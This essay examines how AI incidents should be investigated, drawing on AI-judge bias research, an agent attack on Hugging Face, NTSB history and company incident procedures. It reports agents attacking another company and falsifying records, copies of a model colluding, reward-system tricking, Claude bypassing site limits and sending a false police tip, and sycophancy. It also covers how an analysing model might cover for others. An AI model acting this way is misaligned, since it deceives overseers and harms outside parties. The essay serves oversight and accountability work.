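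Research on AI "judges", models that grade other models' answers, makes it plausible that kinship between models affects their judgements. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, although one Llama model marked its own answers down. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so deleting "GPT" from a transcript before Sol reads it would probably achieve little. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own.

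These studies are about the quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model would excuse its own harmful actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to the investigators' problem by asking ten models to judge whether actions were risky or correct. The models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action as new material. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. But simply telling a model that it had written the code had very little effect.

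This is mildly reassuring about the Hugging Face investigation. An investigator who gives a model a transcript to analyse is presenting new material, so this particular bias should have been weak. The bias would be a much greater worry if OpenAI had reopened an attacking agent's session and asked the agent to assess what it had just done.

The wiki test included a more direct check for loyalty. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from inside an AI company. The researchers then changed "OpenAI" and "GPT" in the logs to "Anthropic" and "Claude", and changed the internet addresses to match. If OpenAI's models had been protecting OpenAI, this should have made them much more likely to suggest an AI company. Sol's score on the relevant findings rose from 15% to 24%, but across the models the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty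 to a particular company. OpenAI's models may be more reluctant to state an uncertain conclusion. The test isn't decisive, because the agents' writing style stayed the same and a model might have recognised it.

If Sol was too charitable, it would tend to undercount deception but be likely to report agents that had tried to warn a human. It found almost no such agents, so charity is unlikely to explain that result, although Sol may still have overlooked a few.

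### Deliberate deception

Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected one. They had reason to worry because other copies of Sol had knowingly joined in out-of-bounds activity, and reading about colluding agents might have made collusion more likely.

The lack of observed lies is fairly weak evidence of Sol's honesty, because most of the checking began with passages that Sol had selected. Sol's findings are more reassuring, because its analysis helped to show that hundreds of agents had attacked another company and that some had falsified their own records. Sol would probably not have revealed this if it had been trying to protect them. A coordinated cover-up would also have required many separate runs, each seeing a small part of the evidence, to make consistent omissions, but a few isolated omissions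 are much harder to rule out.

Greenblatt writes that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage, and that future investigations probably won't have this advantage. The creators of the wiki test put the chance that OpenAI's models were covering for the agents in the test at around 5%. That is only a guess, but it would be uncomfortably high for a human investigator.

### What the safeguards can do

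The obvious way to avoid analysing a model's transcripts with a related model is to use one from another developer. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed this, or whether they asked. OpenAI would have had an understandable reason to object to sending unredacted transcripts of a secret model to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have avoided that problem because OpenAI could have run it on its own machines.

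Hugging Face did use such a model. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the company analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the guardrails on American models interfered. Refusals are an obstacle for investigators. In the wiki test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and Claude Opus 5 handed over to a weaker model during all three of its two-hour runs. However, switching developers need not reduce accuracy much. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.4%, about three points below Sol.

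An AI model from a different developer may still favour the model under investigation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which AI judges favoured models that behaved like them, which could include models from other companies.

Comparing several models has the same weakness. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the malicious acts in a set of transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the acts, but if they tend to miss the same ones, both could still miss up to 20%, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Comparison is most useful for choosing which passages people should read, since any passage on which the models disagree is worth checking.

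Hand-checking random samples helps with all three problems, provided the samples include material the model passed over. Suppose Sol flags 1,000 of 100,000 passages as deceptive, and a reviewer confirms all 1,000. She then reads a random 300 of the 99,000 unflagged passages and finds that three are deceptive. That is 1% of the sample, and 1% of 99,000 is 990, so Sol may have missed about as many deceptive passages as it found. The estimate is rough, but she would not have discovered the problem by reading only the flagged passages.

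De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used a sample of this kind before asking GPT-5 which of 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database had happened at work. Two researchers independently labelled 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.79, and then settled their differences. Kappa between their agreed labels and the model's was 0.66, and it rose to 0.85 after the team revised the instructions to deal with the model's main errors. This is good practice, but the team tested the new instructions on the same 100 incidents they had used to find those errors, so 0.85 is probably too high. Labelling another 100 would have given a fairer figure.

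Investigators can also test the model on questions whose answers they already know. The METR and Redwood team tested its time estimates this way by hiding a known time, estimating it from the others, and comparing the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A similar test for leniency would be easy to build. An investigator could insert the stolen-credentials episode into several ordinary transcripts, include approval from other agents in half of them, and count how often the model classifies the episode as malicious. A deceptive model might recognise the test and behave well, so a good score would be stronger evidence of competence and fairness than of honesty.

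The best protection against a dishonest model is to require it to cite evidence that a person can check. When the analysis agent traced a message to the exact action that wrote it, anyone with the transcripts could confirm the match. A claim that something didn't happen, such as that no agent succeeded in deleting a message, is harder to check because there is no single passage to cite. Investigators with a limited budget should therefore spend it on checking claims of this kind, by running another developer's model over the same transcripts and having people read some of the passages that neither model flagged.

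## What it means for an investigation to be independent

None of the METR and Redwood investigators worked for OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied their evidence, the model that read most of it, and the credits to run that model. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call such a study independent. An investigator can depend on a company in some ways but not others, so it is more useful to ask six narrower questions.

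| Question | How a bad answer can distort the findings |
| --- | --- |
| To whom does the investigator report? | A manager whose own decisions may have contributed can narrow or delay the work |
| Who pays? | An investigator who hopes for more work from the client may soften a criticism |
| Who sets the scope? | The company can exclude the decisions that mattered, and the report can still be accurate about everything else |
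| Who selects and holds the evidence? | The investigator can't request a record she doesn't know about |
| Who controls the published text? | The company can cut a finding, or hold the report back until interest has faded |
| Does the investigator's future access or career depend on the company? | She may avoid offending the company without anyone asking her to |

An inquiry can be independent in one respect but not in another. According to Aviation Week's *The Safety Board Study*, Jim Hall, the chairman of the NTSB, spent $400,000 of the agency's money in 1999 on a study of the agency by RAND, a nonprofit research institute. Although the NTSB paid for the study, RAND published the results under its own name, and they included some sharp criticism. Flight International reported that RAND found the agency "insular" for not using the expertise of other agencies and universities. The payment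 might still have mattered. RAND also found that the NTSB had too few staff, which supported Hall's repeated requests to the government for more investigators and may have made the criticism easier for the agency to accept.

Control of the evidence is probably the most important of the six, because readers can't allow for a document they don't know exists, whereas they can discount a report if they know who paid for it.

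### Independent of whom?

Suppose the clothing retailer's internal auditor investigates the coat incident. She has never worked on the chatbot, and the chatbot team can't dismiss her or edit her report, so she is independent of the product team. But she can't be independent of the company, which pays her and whose chief executive can overrule her boss. She would probably feel free to report that the team had tested the chatbot badly, but she would find it harder to report that the team had skipped tests because the chief executive insisted on launching in April.

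The NTSB was once in a similar position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated it completely under a 1974 law. The NTSB explains that it often has to investigate whether one of the department's own agencies, such as the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), helped cause an accident. An investigator inside the department could be independent of the FAA, but not of the officials who oversaw both.

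Independence is also different from impartiality. It depends on who employs, pays and instructs the investigator, while impartiality is how fairly she weighs the evidence. MacLean's professionals had no stake in the exploding tyre but still leaned towards blaming the worker. An engineer, on the other hand, might investigate her own code honestly and conclude that she was at fault.

Outsiders can't tell an honest engineer from one who is protecting herself. Stanford Law School's *Amid Independent Inquiry of Jacob Blake's Shooting, Advocates Question Wisconsin's Police Reviews* quotes the same objection, that outsiders find it difficult to trust the results of an agency with a conflict of interest, however conscientious the agency is. Independence therefore has some value even when it doesn't change the findings, because it gives outsiders a reason to believe them.

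An investigator can have both qualities and still be incompetent. If the retailer hired a retired judge with no stake in the outcome, she might be fair but not realise that the archive should also contain the system instructions.

### The conflict between independence and knowledge

The people who built a system usually understand it best. They know where its records are, which warnings are routine and what changed last week. An outsider has to learn this during the investigation, mostly by asking the builders. For example, METR and Redwood needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts.

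For advanced AI models, it is difficult to find someone who has the knowledge to investigate an incident and no stake in the result. Much of the relevant experience comes from working at one of a few companies. A former employee may still have friends or shares there, and a rival's engineers have an interest in the result and in learning the company's secrets.

Aviation investigators face the same conflict, since few people outside Boeing know a Boeing aircraft as well as its designers do. The NTSB addresses this with its party system, under which manufacturers help establish the facts but take no part in the NTSB's analysis.

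After a crash, the NTSB invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions, to become "parties" to the investigation. The FAA is a party by law, but the NTSB chooses the others, and its *The Party System* states that their members report to the NTSB. Each organisation must send technical staff, and the NTSB bars lawyers, insurers' representatives and anyone pursuing a claim. An NTSB presentation published by the National Academies adds that parties must share information with one another and avoid talking to the media about the accident.

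The parties' experts work in groups on different parts of the investigation. The chairman of each group writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB puts it in a public file. The NTSB then analyses the facts without the parties. The parties and the public can propose findings, but NTSB staff write the draft report. The five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft, according to the NTSB (2024).

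The system's critics object that the companies with the most to lose are helping to determine the cause. Its defenders reply that everyone involved has a conflict of interest, so the parties have reason to check one another, as Salon (1999) reported. This argument has some merit, since a pilots' union has a motive to look for faults in an aircraft and the manufacturer has a motive to look for mistakes by the pilots. *Remarks by Jim Hall, Chairman* credits the pilots' union with providing valuable documents about an icing problem after an ATR-72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. The union also supported tests that led to changes in the aircraft's design.

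But this protection depends on a rival party having the evidence or knowing that it exists. If only the manufacturer knows that a document exists, the airline and the pilots' union can't point out that it is missing.

The NTSB does well on most of the six questions. Taxpayers fund it, Congress requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents, and it controls its own report. It doesn't need a manufacturer's goodwill to get access to the next crash. According to the NTSB's *1999 Annual Report*, it has no authority to regulate, fund or operate transport, so it has few decisions of its own to defend. Its main weakness is that it relies on manufacturers for much of the evidence.

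### The study Boeing did not hand over

In July 1996, a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators soon began looking at the centre wing fuel tank and how hot it could become. Boeing was a party to the investigation and assigned experts from its commercial aircraft division to work with the NTSB full-time.

GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's investigative office, describes what happened when the NTSB asked Boeing to search its records for information about heating in centre fuel tanks. Boeing's commercial division replied that the company had no data from tests of heat building up inside the centre tank of a 747. But in 1980, Boeing's military division had studied overheating centre tanks in the E-4B, the military version of the 747. It had warned the US Air Force of a potential safety problem under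 certain circumstances and suggested precautions such as flying with the centre tank empty.

| Date | What happened to the 1980 study |
| --- | --- |
| 1996 | Boeing's commercial division searches its records and misses the study |
| December 1997 | A librarian in the military division finds it while clearing out old material; the division decides that it belongs to the Air Force and hands it over |
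| March 1999 | The Air Force puts it on the agenda of a meeting; NTSB and Boeing commercial staff say they had not heard of it before |
| After the meeting | The NTSB asks for the whole study and receives a summary |
| June 1999 | The Air Force provides the full study after a Senate subcommittee intervenes |

Boeing's commercial division admitted to GAO that it should have found the study in 1996, and blamed human error for an incomplete search. CBS News reported that victims' families accused the company of hiding it. Boeing (1999) then announced in a press release that congressional investigators said it had not intentionally withheld the study. This went further than GAO's letter, in which GAO reported that Boeing officials knew of no intentional withholding but made no finding of its own about intent.

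The failed search in 1996 was plausibly an honest mistake, because a different division had written the study for a different customer. The delay after December 1997 is harder to excuse. Boeing's military division had the study by then, while the NTSB was investigating an exploded 747 fuel tank, but the NTSB did not hear about it for another 15 months. The military division and the Air Force both described it as a study of operations or readiness, not safety. They may have been sincere, but people with a stake were deciding whether evidence was relevant, and the NTSB should have made that decision.

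The omission probably did limited damage to the findings about Flight 800. By December 1996, five months after the crash, the NTSB had recommended changes to deal with heat in centre tanks. It also measured temperatures in a 747's tanks during nine test flights. Boeing had initially told investigators that the temperature inside the tank could not rise above a certain level, and it backed away from this claim only after it and the NTSB had run tests. The NTSB's final *Aircraft Accident Report* concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank, probably because of a short circuit outside it, and listed the 747's design among the contributing factors.

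The NTSB's chairman and its director of aviation safety told GAO that having the study of a military 747 in 1996 would have saved time and resources. They also thought it might have helped in 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded in Manila, and that the safety recommendations might then have come sooner. If so, the delay mattered far more than the cost of a few test flights. But the study would have helped in 1990 only if the NTSB had recognised that it applied to a much smaller aircraft.

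Excluding Boeing from the analysis could not have prevented this failure, because it happened while the parties were gathering facts. The NTSB needed a better way to check Boeing's search for records. When a company says it has no relevant records, investigators should ask which archives its staff searched, what terms they used, and which divisions they left out. They should also ask other organisations that might have copies, such as the Air Force in this case. The test flights were another good check, because they let the NTSB compare Boeing's claims about temperature with measurements.

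### What RAND concluded

The RAND study Hall commissioned covered the party system. In an earlier speech, *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he said he had asked for RAND's help because several extraordinarily complex accidents and an aggressive press had put the system under stress. He appears to have given the speech in 1998, before the NTSB learned of the 1980 study, so he probably didn't commission the RAND study in response to Boeing's omission.

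*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the NTSB's party process works well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could jeopardise an investigation's integrity or appear to. It recommended strengthening the process rather than abolishing it. It also found that poor training, equipment, facilities and control of information seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. An agency with full legal authority over a manufacturer's engineers can still depend on them if its own staff can't tell when an answer is incomplete.

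They also recommended modernising investigative methods, managing staff better, and giving a "more expansive statement of causation". The last change would probably have improved the Tempe report 19 years later, which stated the probable cause narrowly.

Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air-safety campaign group, highlighted another of RAND's suggestions, that people who were not parties to an investigation, such as claimants and their lawyers, could ask the NTSB to reconsider a case if a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. This is sensible because a victims' lawyer has a strong motive to find a document that the manufacturer missed, and the NTSB could use it without giving the lawyer any say in the analysis.

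After the review, the Congressional Research Service noted that some experts still wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but a university engineer would still need Boeing to explain how it had built the aircraft. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 32 unions, fully backed the party process in *TTD Fully Supports NTSB Accident Investigation Party Process*, though unions can themselves be parties and would lose influence without it.

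The shortage of investigators also affects independence. InvestigateTV's *Fly By* found that, over several years, the NTSB left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes. Sending the FAA is better than sending nobody, but the FAA's own rules or inspections may have contributed to the crash.

### Should builders ever lead?

A company could adopt a rule that builders may assist an inquiry into their own system but never lead it. One reason for this rule is that the builders' own decisions are among the possible causes of almost any serious incident. Even when a customer deliberately misuses an AI model, the choice of safeguards may have contributed.

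The person leading an investigation makes many small choices that no one else reviews, such as which records to request, which explanation to test first and when to stop. These choices can change the result, as they did when METR and Redwood kept asking OpenAI for more transcripts.

The case for the rule also assumes that builders would make these choices worse than other people would, and the evidence for this is weaker. Boeing's first claim about the temperature in the tank might have been defensive, or its engineers might have believed it. Outsiders have their own biases and may miss things a builder would notice immediately. A fair test would have builders and outsiders investigate the same incidents separately, then compare their findings. Without such a test, we can only guess at the size of the difference, though builders would still find it harder than outsiders to convince the public.

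Finally, someone other than the builders has to be able to lead the investigation while still using what the builders know. The inquiry into Flight 800 is good evidence that this is possible, because Boeing's engineers worked under the NTSB's direction and the NTSB still criticised Boeing's design. But the NTSB had decades of experience, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* puts its staff at about 400. If three outsiders with a week on site depend on the builders to explain every record, the builders may in effect be leading the investigation.

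Supporters of builder-led inquiries can reply that outside investigators are slower. A builder can start within minutes, while an outsider may still be negotiating access a week later. Builders can also follow details that would take an outsider days to understand. An outsider would probably have taken much longer than Anthropic's engineers to trace the 2025 compiler bug.

Builders may also repair a fault more thoroughly if they discovered its cause themselves. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. In October 1999, nearly three years after the NTSB's first recommendations about centre fuel tanks, the FAA was still proposing rules to carry out some of them. However, a team that must make the repair has a reason to prefer causes that are easy to fix. The retailer's chatbot team, for example, would rather replace an outdated document than rebuild its testing.

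In commercial spaceflight, the builders do more of the investigating. In a letter to President Biden, Johnson and Lucas explained that the FAA had authority to investigate launch accidents and required the companies it licensed to prepare accident investigation plans. In *Commercial Space Travel Needs The NTSB*, four former NTSB chairmen, including Hall and Hart, argued instead for keeping the regulator and the investigator separate, as in aviation. They are hardly neutral about their old agency, but they are right that a regulator may have to examine its own decision to grant a licence.

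Banning builders from leading investigations would be too strict for most incidents. Builders should lead when the harm is small, the company can reverse it, and the likely cause is a technical fault that they can test. The coat incident meets these conditions, and bringing in an outsider would add weeks of delay and cost far more than the refund.

The case for having an outsider lead the investigation is much stronger when an incident has seriously harmed people outside the company, or could easily have done so. It is also stronger when the company's decisions about release, staffing or monitoring may have contributed, and when only the company has the records. The attack on Hugging Face met all these conditions. The investigation needed OpenAI's engineers to explain the system, but someone else should have decided which questions to ask and when they had been answered. If a serious fault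 never affected anyone outside the company, an internal unit separate from the product team may be a reasonable compromise.

Nobody knows at the start how serious an incident will become. The alert of 27 June, for example, looked routine. A company should therefore let the builders begin the investigation, but decide in advance what would make them hand over the lead, such as evidence that an agent had reached a system outside its test. The builders should also copy the records before repairing anything, because even an independent investigator cannot later recover records that a repair has erased.

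## How AI companies organise investigations internally

When an incident becomes too serious for the builders to lead the investigation, someone else in the company has to take over. At the clothing retailer, that could be a colleague from another team, a manager in charge of incidents, or the internal auditor. Companies commonly use four arrangements, and a large company may use all four, depending on how severe the incident is.

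| Arrangement | Who leads | Who reviews the findings | Who can stop work | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blameless review by the owning team | The team's manager or an engineer | Colleagues on the same team | The team | The team, and often other engineers |
| Owning team's review with outside questioning | The team's manager or an engineer | Someone from another team, who must approve the review | The team; the outside reviewer can only refuse to close the review | Other engineers, and sometimes customers |
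| Central incident team | A safety or security manager | Specialists and senior managers | The incident manager, if the company has given her that power | Executives |
| Internal audit or board committee | An auditor, or a firm the committee hires | The committee | Usually the chief executive, on the board's instructions | The board |

In a blameless review, investigators may name people to explain what they knew and did, but don't try to decide who was at fault. The retailer's employee who passed the conversation about the coat could then admit, without fearing a reprimand, that she had been skimming the longer answers.

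Even when a company promises not to blame anyone, a team investigating its own incident may avoid looking for causes it doesn't want to find. If the chatbot team's manager set the quota of 200 conversations, for example, she would also be deciding whether that quota contributed to the incident.

### When another team has to approve the review

One remedy is to have people from other teams question the findings. GitLab, which makes software for storing and testing code, publishes a procedure for this. Its *Incident Review* requires the team that owns the faulty service to run the review, with "no exceptions", because that team knows the service best and will have to keep it reliable afterwards. The team can't close the review until a "Bar Raiser" approves it. Bar Raisers are managers and senior engineers who ask hard questions but don't run the investigation.

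Reviewers mostly check that the remedies match the causes. If a code change caused the incident, for example, GitLab considers the review unfinished until at least one remedy makes a similar defect less likely to get through. It also treats slow detection as a cause that needs its own remedy. If the chatbot team proposed only to replace the outdated returns policy, a Bar Raiser would ask why the launch tests missed the error and why nobody noticed it for five weeks.

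GitLab requires a review for every serious incident that affects users, and anyone can request one for a lesser incident. These rules help protect against a team playing down its own mistakes. Each week, engineers and managers can discuss the latest serious incidents while the reviews are still open.

The procedure has two weaknesses. A Bar Raiser relies on the team's account, so she is more likely to notice an unanswered question than a missing record. She is also a peer of the person she questions, and may find it awkward to criticise their shared manager's decisions. GitLab expects teams to close reviews within five working days of resolving an incident, which is sensible for an ordinary outage but would have been far too short for the attack on Hugging Face.

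### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three "lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body. The first line is the staff who make and run the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is risk specialists, such as compliance staff, who set rules and challenge the product staff's decisions. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

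In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed applying the three lines of defense model to AI companies. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance specialists the second, and internal audit the third. He argued that this could expose risks that nobody was managing because each group assumed another was responsible, and that it could help the board oversee management.

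In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors could identify risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices.

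That ability is probably the hardest of these to secure in AI. An auditor who checked only that staff had recorded a reason for closing every alert might approve the decision of 27 June to let OpenAI's hacking test continue, because the responders had investigated and found an explanation. Only an auditor who understood the agents' messages would see that the explanation was inadequate.

Many banks had all three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks, so the model isn't sufficient, but it is useful for finding gaps in responsibility. At an AI company, the best use of internal audit might be to check other people's investigations. Auditors could take ten closed cases a year, obtain the original records themselves, and check whether those records support the findings. They would need to lead an investigation only when executives' decisions may have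 contributed to the incident, since a central incident team usually reports to those executives.

### OpenAI's review of the flattering update

Product teams can have good measurements and still be wrong, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. It published its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. (Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

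Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's release checks did not include a test for it.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

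The A/B tests were weak evidence about whether the update was sycophantic. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it came to believe that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model could score well in both training and the A/B tests for the same reason. The testers judged the model differently, so their vague unease was more informative than it seemed.

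OpenAI published the review under its own name and did not say who carried it out. The review was fairly candid, since OpenAI blamed the decision to release as well as the training. But readers can't tell who made that decision, whether a deadline influenced it, or whether the testers could have appealed to anyone.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised better evaluations and an optional early testing phase for users. It reported sycophancy test results when it launched GPT-5 that August, so it seems to have kept part of the promise. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether testers can now block a release, because companies rarely announce the releases they stop.

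### OpenAI's plan after the attack on Hugging Face

The 2025 review mostly covered decisions made before a release. The last part of OpenAI's August 2026 report on Hugging Face discusses what should happen when staff or monitoring software notice a model misbehaving. OpenAI is adding a protocol for this to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts, and each leaves an important question unanswered.

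| What OpenAI plans to set | What it has not said in the report |
| --- | --- |
| Levels of severity, with triggers such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents | Who chooses the level, and whether the research team can lower it |
| A route for alerts from monitoring software and reports from employees | Whether an employee can go around her own manager |
| A list of the teams that must take part in a response | Which team leads, and whether anyone has to stand aside |
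| Authority to pause work, isolate systems, contact affected parties and approve a restart | Who will hold each of these powers |

The existing plan may answer some of these questions, but OpenAI's description of it mainly covers bringing teams together and includes nothing about separating investigators from the researchers whose work they examine. OpenAI expects to need people from alignment, safety, security and post-training, the stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Post-training staff help build the model, so OpenAI needs them on the response, but it could still bar them from leading the investigation.

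The same problem affects decisions made within minutes. OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. They have 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the researchers running the experiment can help decide that the alert is false.

Anthropic's software flags flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. In its post of 31 August 2026, the company reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers had built those environments, so the dismissals may have been ordinary mistakes. Either way, requiring a second person from outside the team to agree before anyone dismisses a serious alert would be a simple precaution.

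OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. This is probably the best part of the plan, because it would work even if the person on duty is asleep, busy or reluctant to upset a colleague.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the planned changes. The advisory group judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while the committee oversees safety practices independently of management. OpenAI doesn't say what either body asked for or changed. Their review is reassuring only to the extent that they could have sent the work back.

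OpenAI's separate review of how it handles alignment incidents could resolve many of the open questions about the decision of 27 June. In its August report, the company did not name the person leading this review or commit to publishing the findings. The incident responders should not lead the review, because it concerns their own judgement. OpenAI's board committee would be a natural recipient of the findings.

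### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has published several examples of stopping work over safety concerns. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to trick its reward system. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

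After discovering the July incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Earlier in the year, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria each team had to meet before going back.

This is good evidence that Anthropic can put safety work ahead of product work. It is weaker evidence about investigators' powers, because the company doesn't say who ordered each pause or whether an investigator could have ordered one over the affected team's objections. The spring effort also missed the break-ins, which occurred in evaluations built by an outside firm. Anthropic had concentrated on its own systems and generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

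The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main set of safety commitments, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report possible breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. It also committed the company to developing internal procedures for incidents. In March 2026 Anthropic updated its separate policy on reporting such breaches and protecting staff from retaliation.

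These channels are valuable, but they are for reporting possible breaches of a policy, and a new kind of model behaviour could be alarming without breaching one. The company would need to tell staff that they can use the same channel for such cases, or give them another one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyses the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It says the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve Anthropic's risk assessment when the decision to proceed depends partly on how little risk its model would add to that from other companies' models. The requirement covers decisions about future risk, and GovAI does not present it as a way of investigating incidents.

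Anthropic's risk reports offer a useful model for incident reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might work against people's interests. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published along with a review by METR. Readers can therefore see who made the argument, who challenged it and where they disagreed. Anthropic also asked an internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on the redactions in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

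Publication can also expose mistakes. Three days after releasing the update, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. The original error may have been just loose wording, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the monitoring.

Named reviewers would have been particularly helpful in July, when Anthropic announced its first explanation of the break-ins within a week of discovering them. In its September reassessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A reviewer with the authority to ask for the evidence might have caught the overstatement without delaying the warning to the affected organisations.

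Anthropic publishes a report on its models' behaviour with each new model, and risk reports every three to six months. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is part of an effort to report on model behaviour between these publications. It covers less serious cases, such as Claude getting around a restriction to reach data that normally required a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

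One of those organisations, the Philadelphia police department, has identified itself. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the department a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators at the department's crime centre. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

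Anthropic reasonably considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins. But the people affected judge severity differently, and a company that sets its reporting rules only by its own estimate of harm may be slow to tell them. An internal procedure should therefore have a separate trigger for any unauthorised contact with an outside organisation, however minor it appears.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

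The safety frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 mainly covered whether to develop or release a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned internal councils to review the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, said the company would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk the company could not reduce. Neither framework specified who would investigate an incident.

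xAI went a little further in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework. It promised to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, and to carry out a post-mortem after a serious event that would look at systemic factors such as safety culture. This is a better description of an investigation than most developers offered at the time. But xAI did not say whether the risk owner would lead the post-mortem. If so, the person responsible for preventing the event would be judging why prevention had failed.

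The public frameworks, OpenAI's August report and Anthropic's post of 31 August don't show who an incident investigator reports to, though these companies may have more detailed internal procedures. Outsiders can't reliably infer this from job titles or the names on a report, because someone from a safety team may still report to the executive in charge of research.

### Access, delays and follow-up

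A company can start testing its investigators' independence by checking whether they can get records without the product team's consent. Internal auditors have the strongest formal position, because their charters usually entitle them to access any record or employee they need. At GitLab, the owning team already has its own records, but the company's published procedure gives the Bar Raiser no separate power to obtain them.

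Investigators' right to see records is of little use if only the product team knows where to find them. Anthropic's investigators missed a set of transcripts in July even though they could search the company's transcripts freely. It would help if, every few months, someone outside the product team tried to retrieve a particular week's transcripts, system instructions and staff messages without the team's help. If this took two weeks, the company would learn before an incident that its records are too hard to find without the product team.

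The company should ask whether an investigator can delay a release. In 2025, OpenAI's testers could express concern, but the company still went ahead with the release. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but this doesn't give an investigator the right to insist on a pause.

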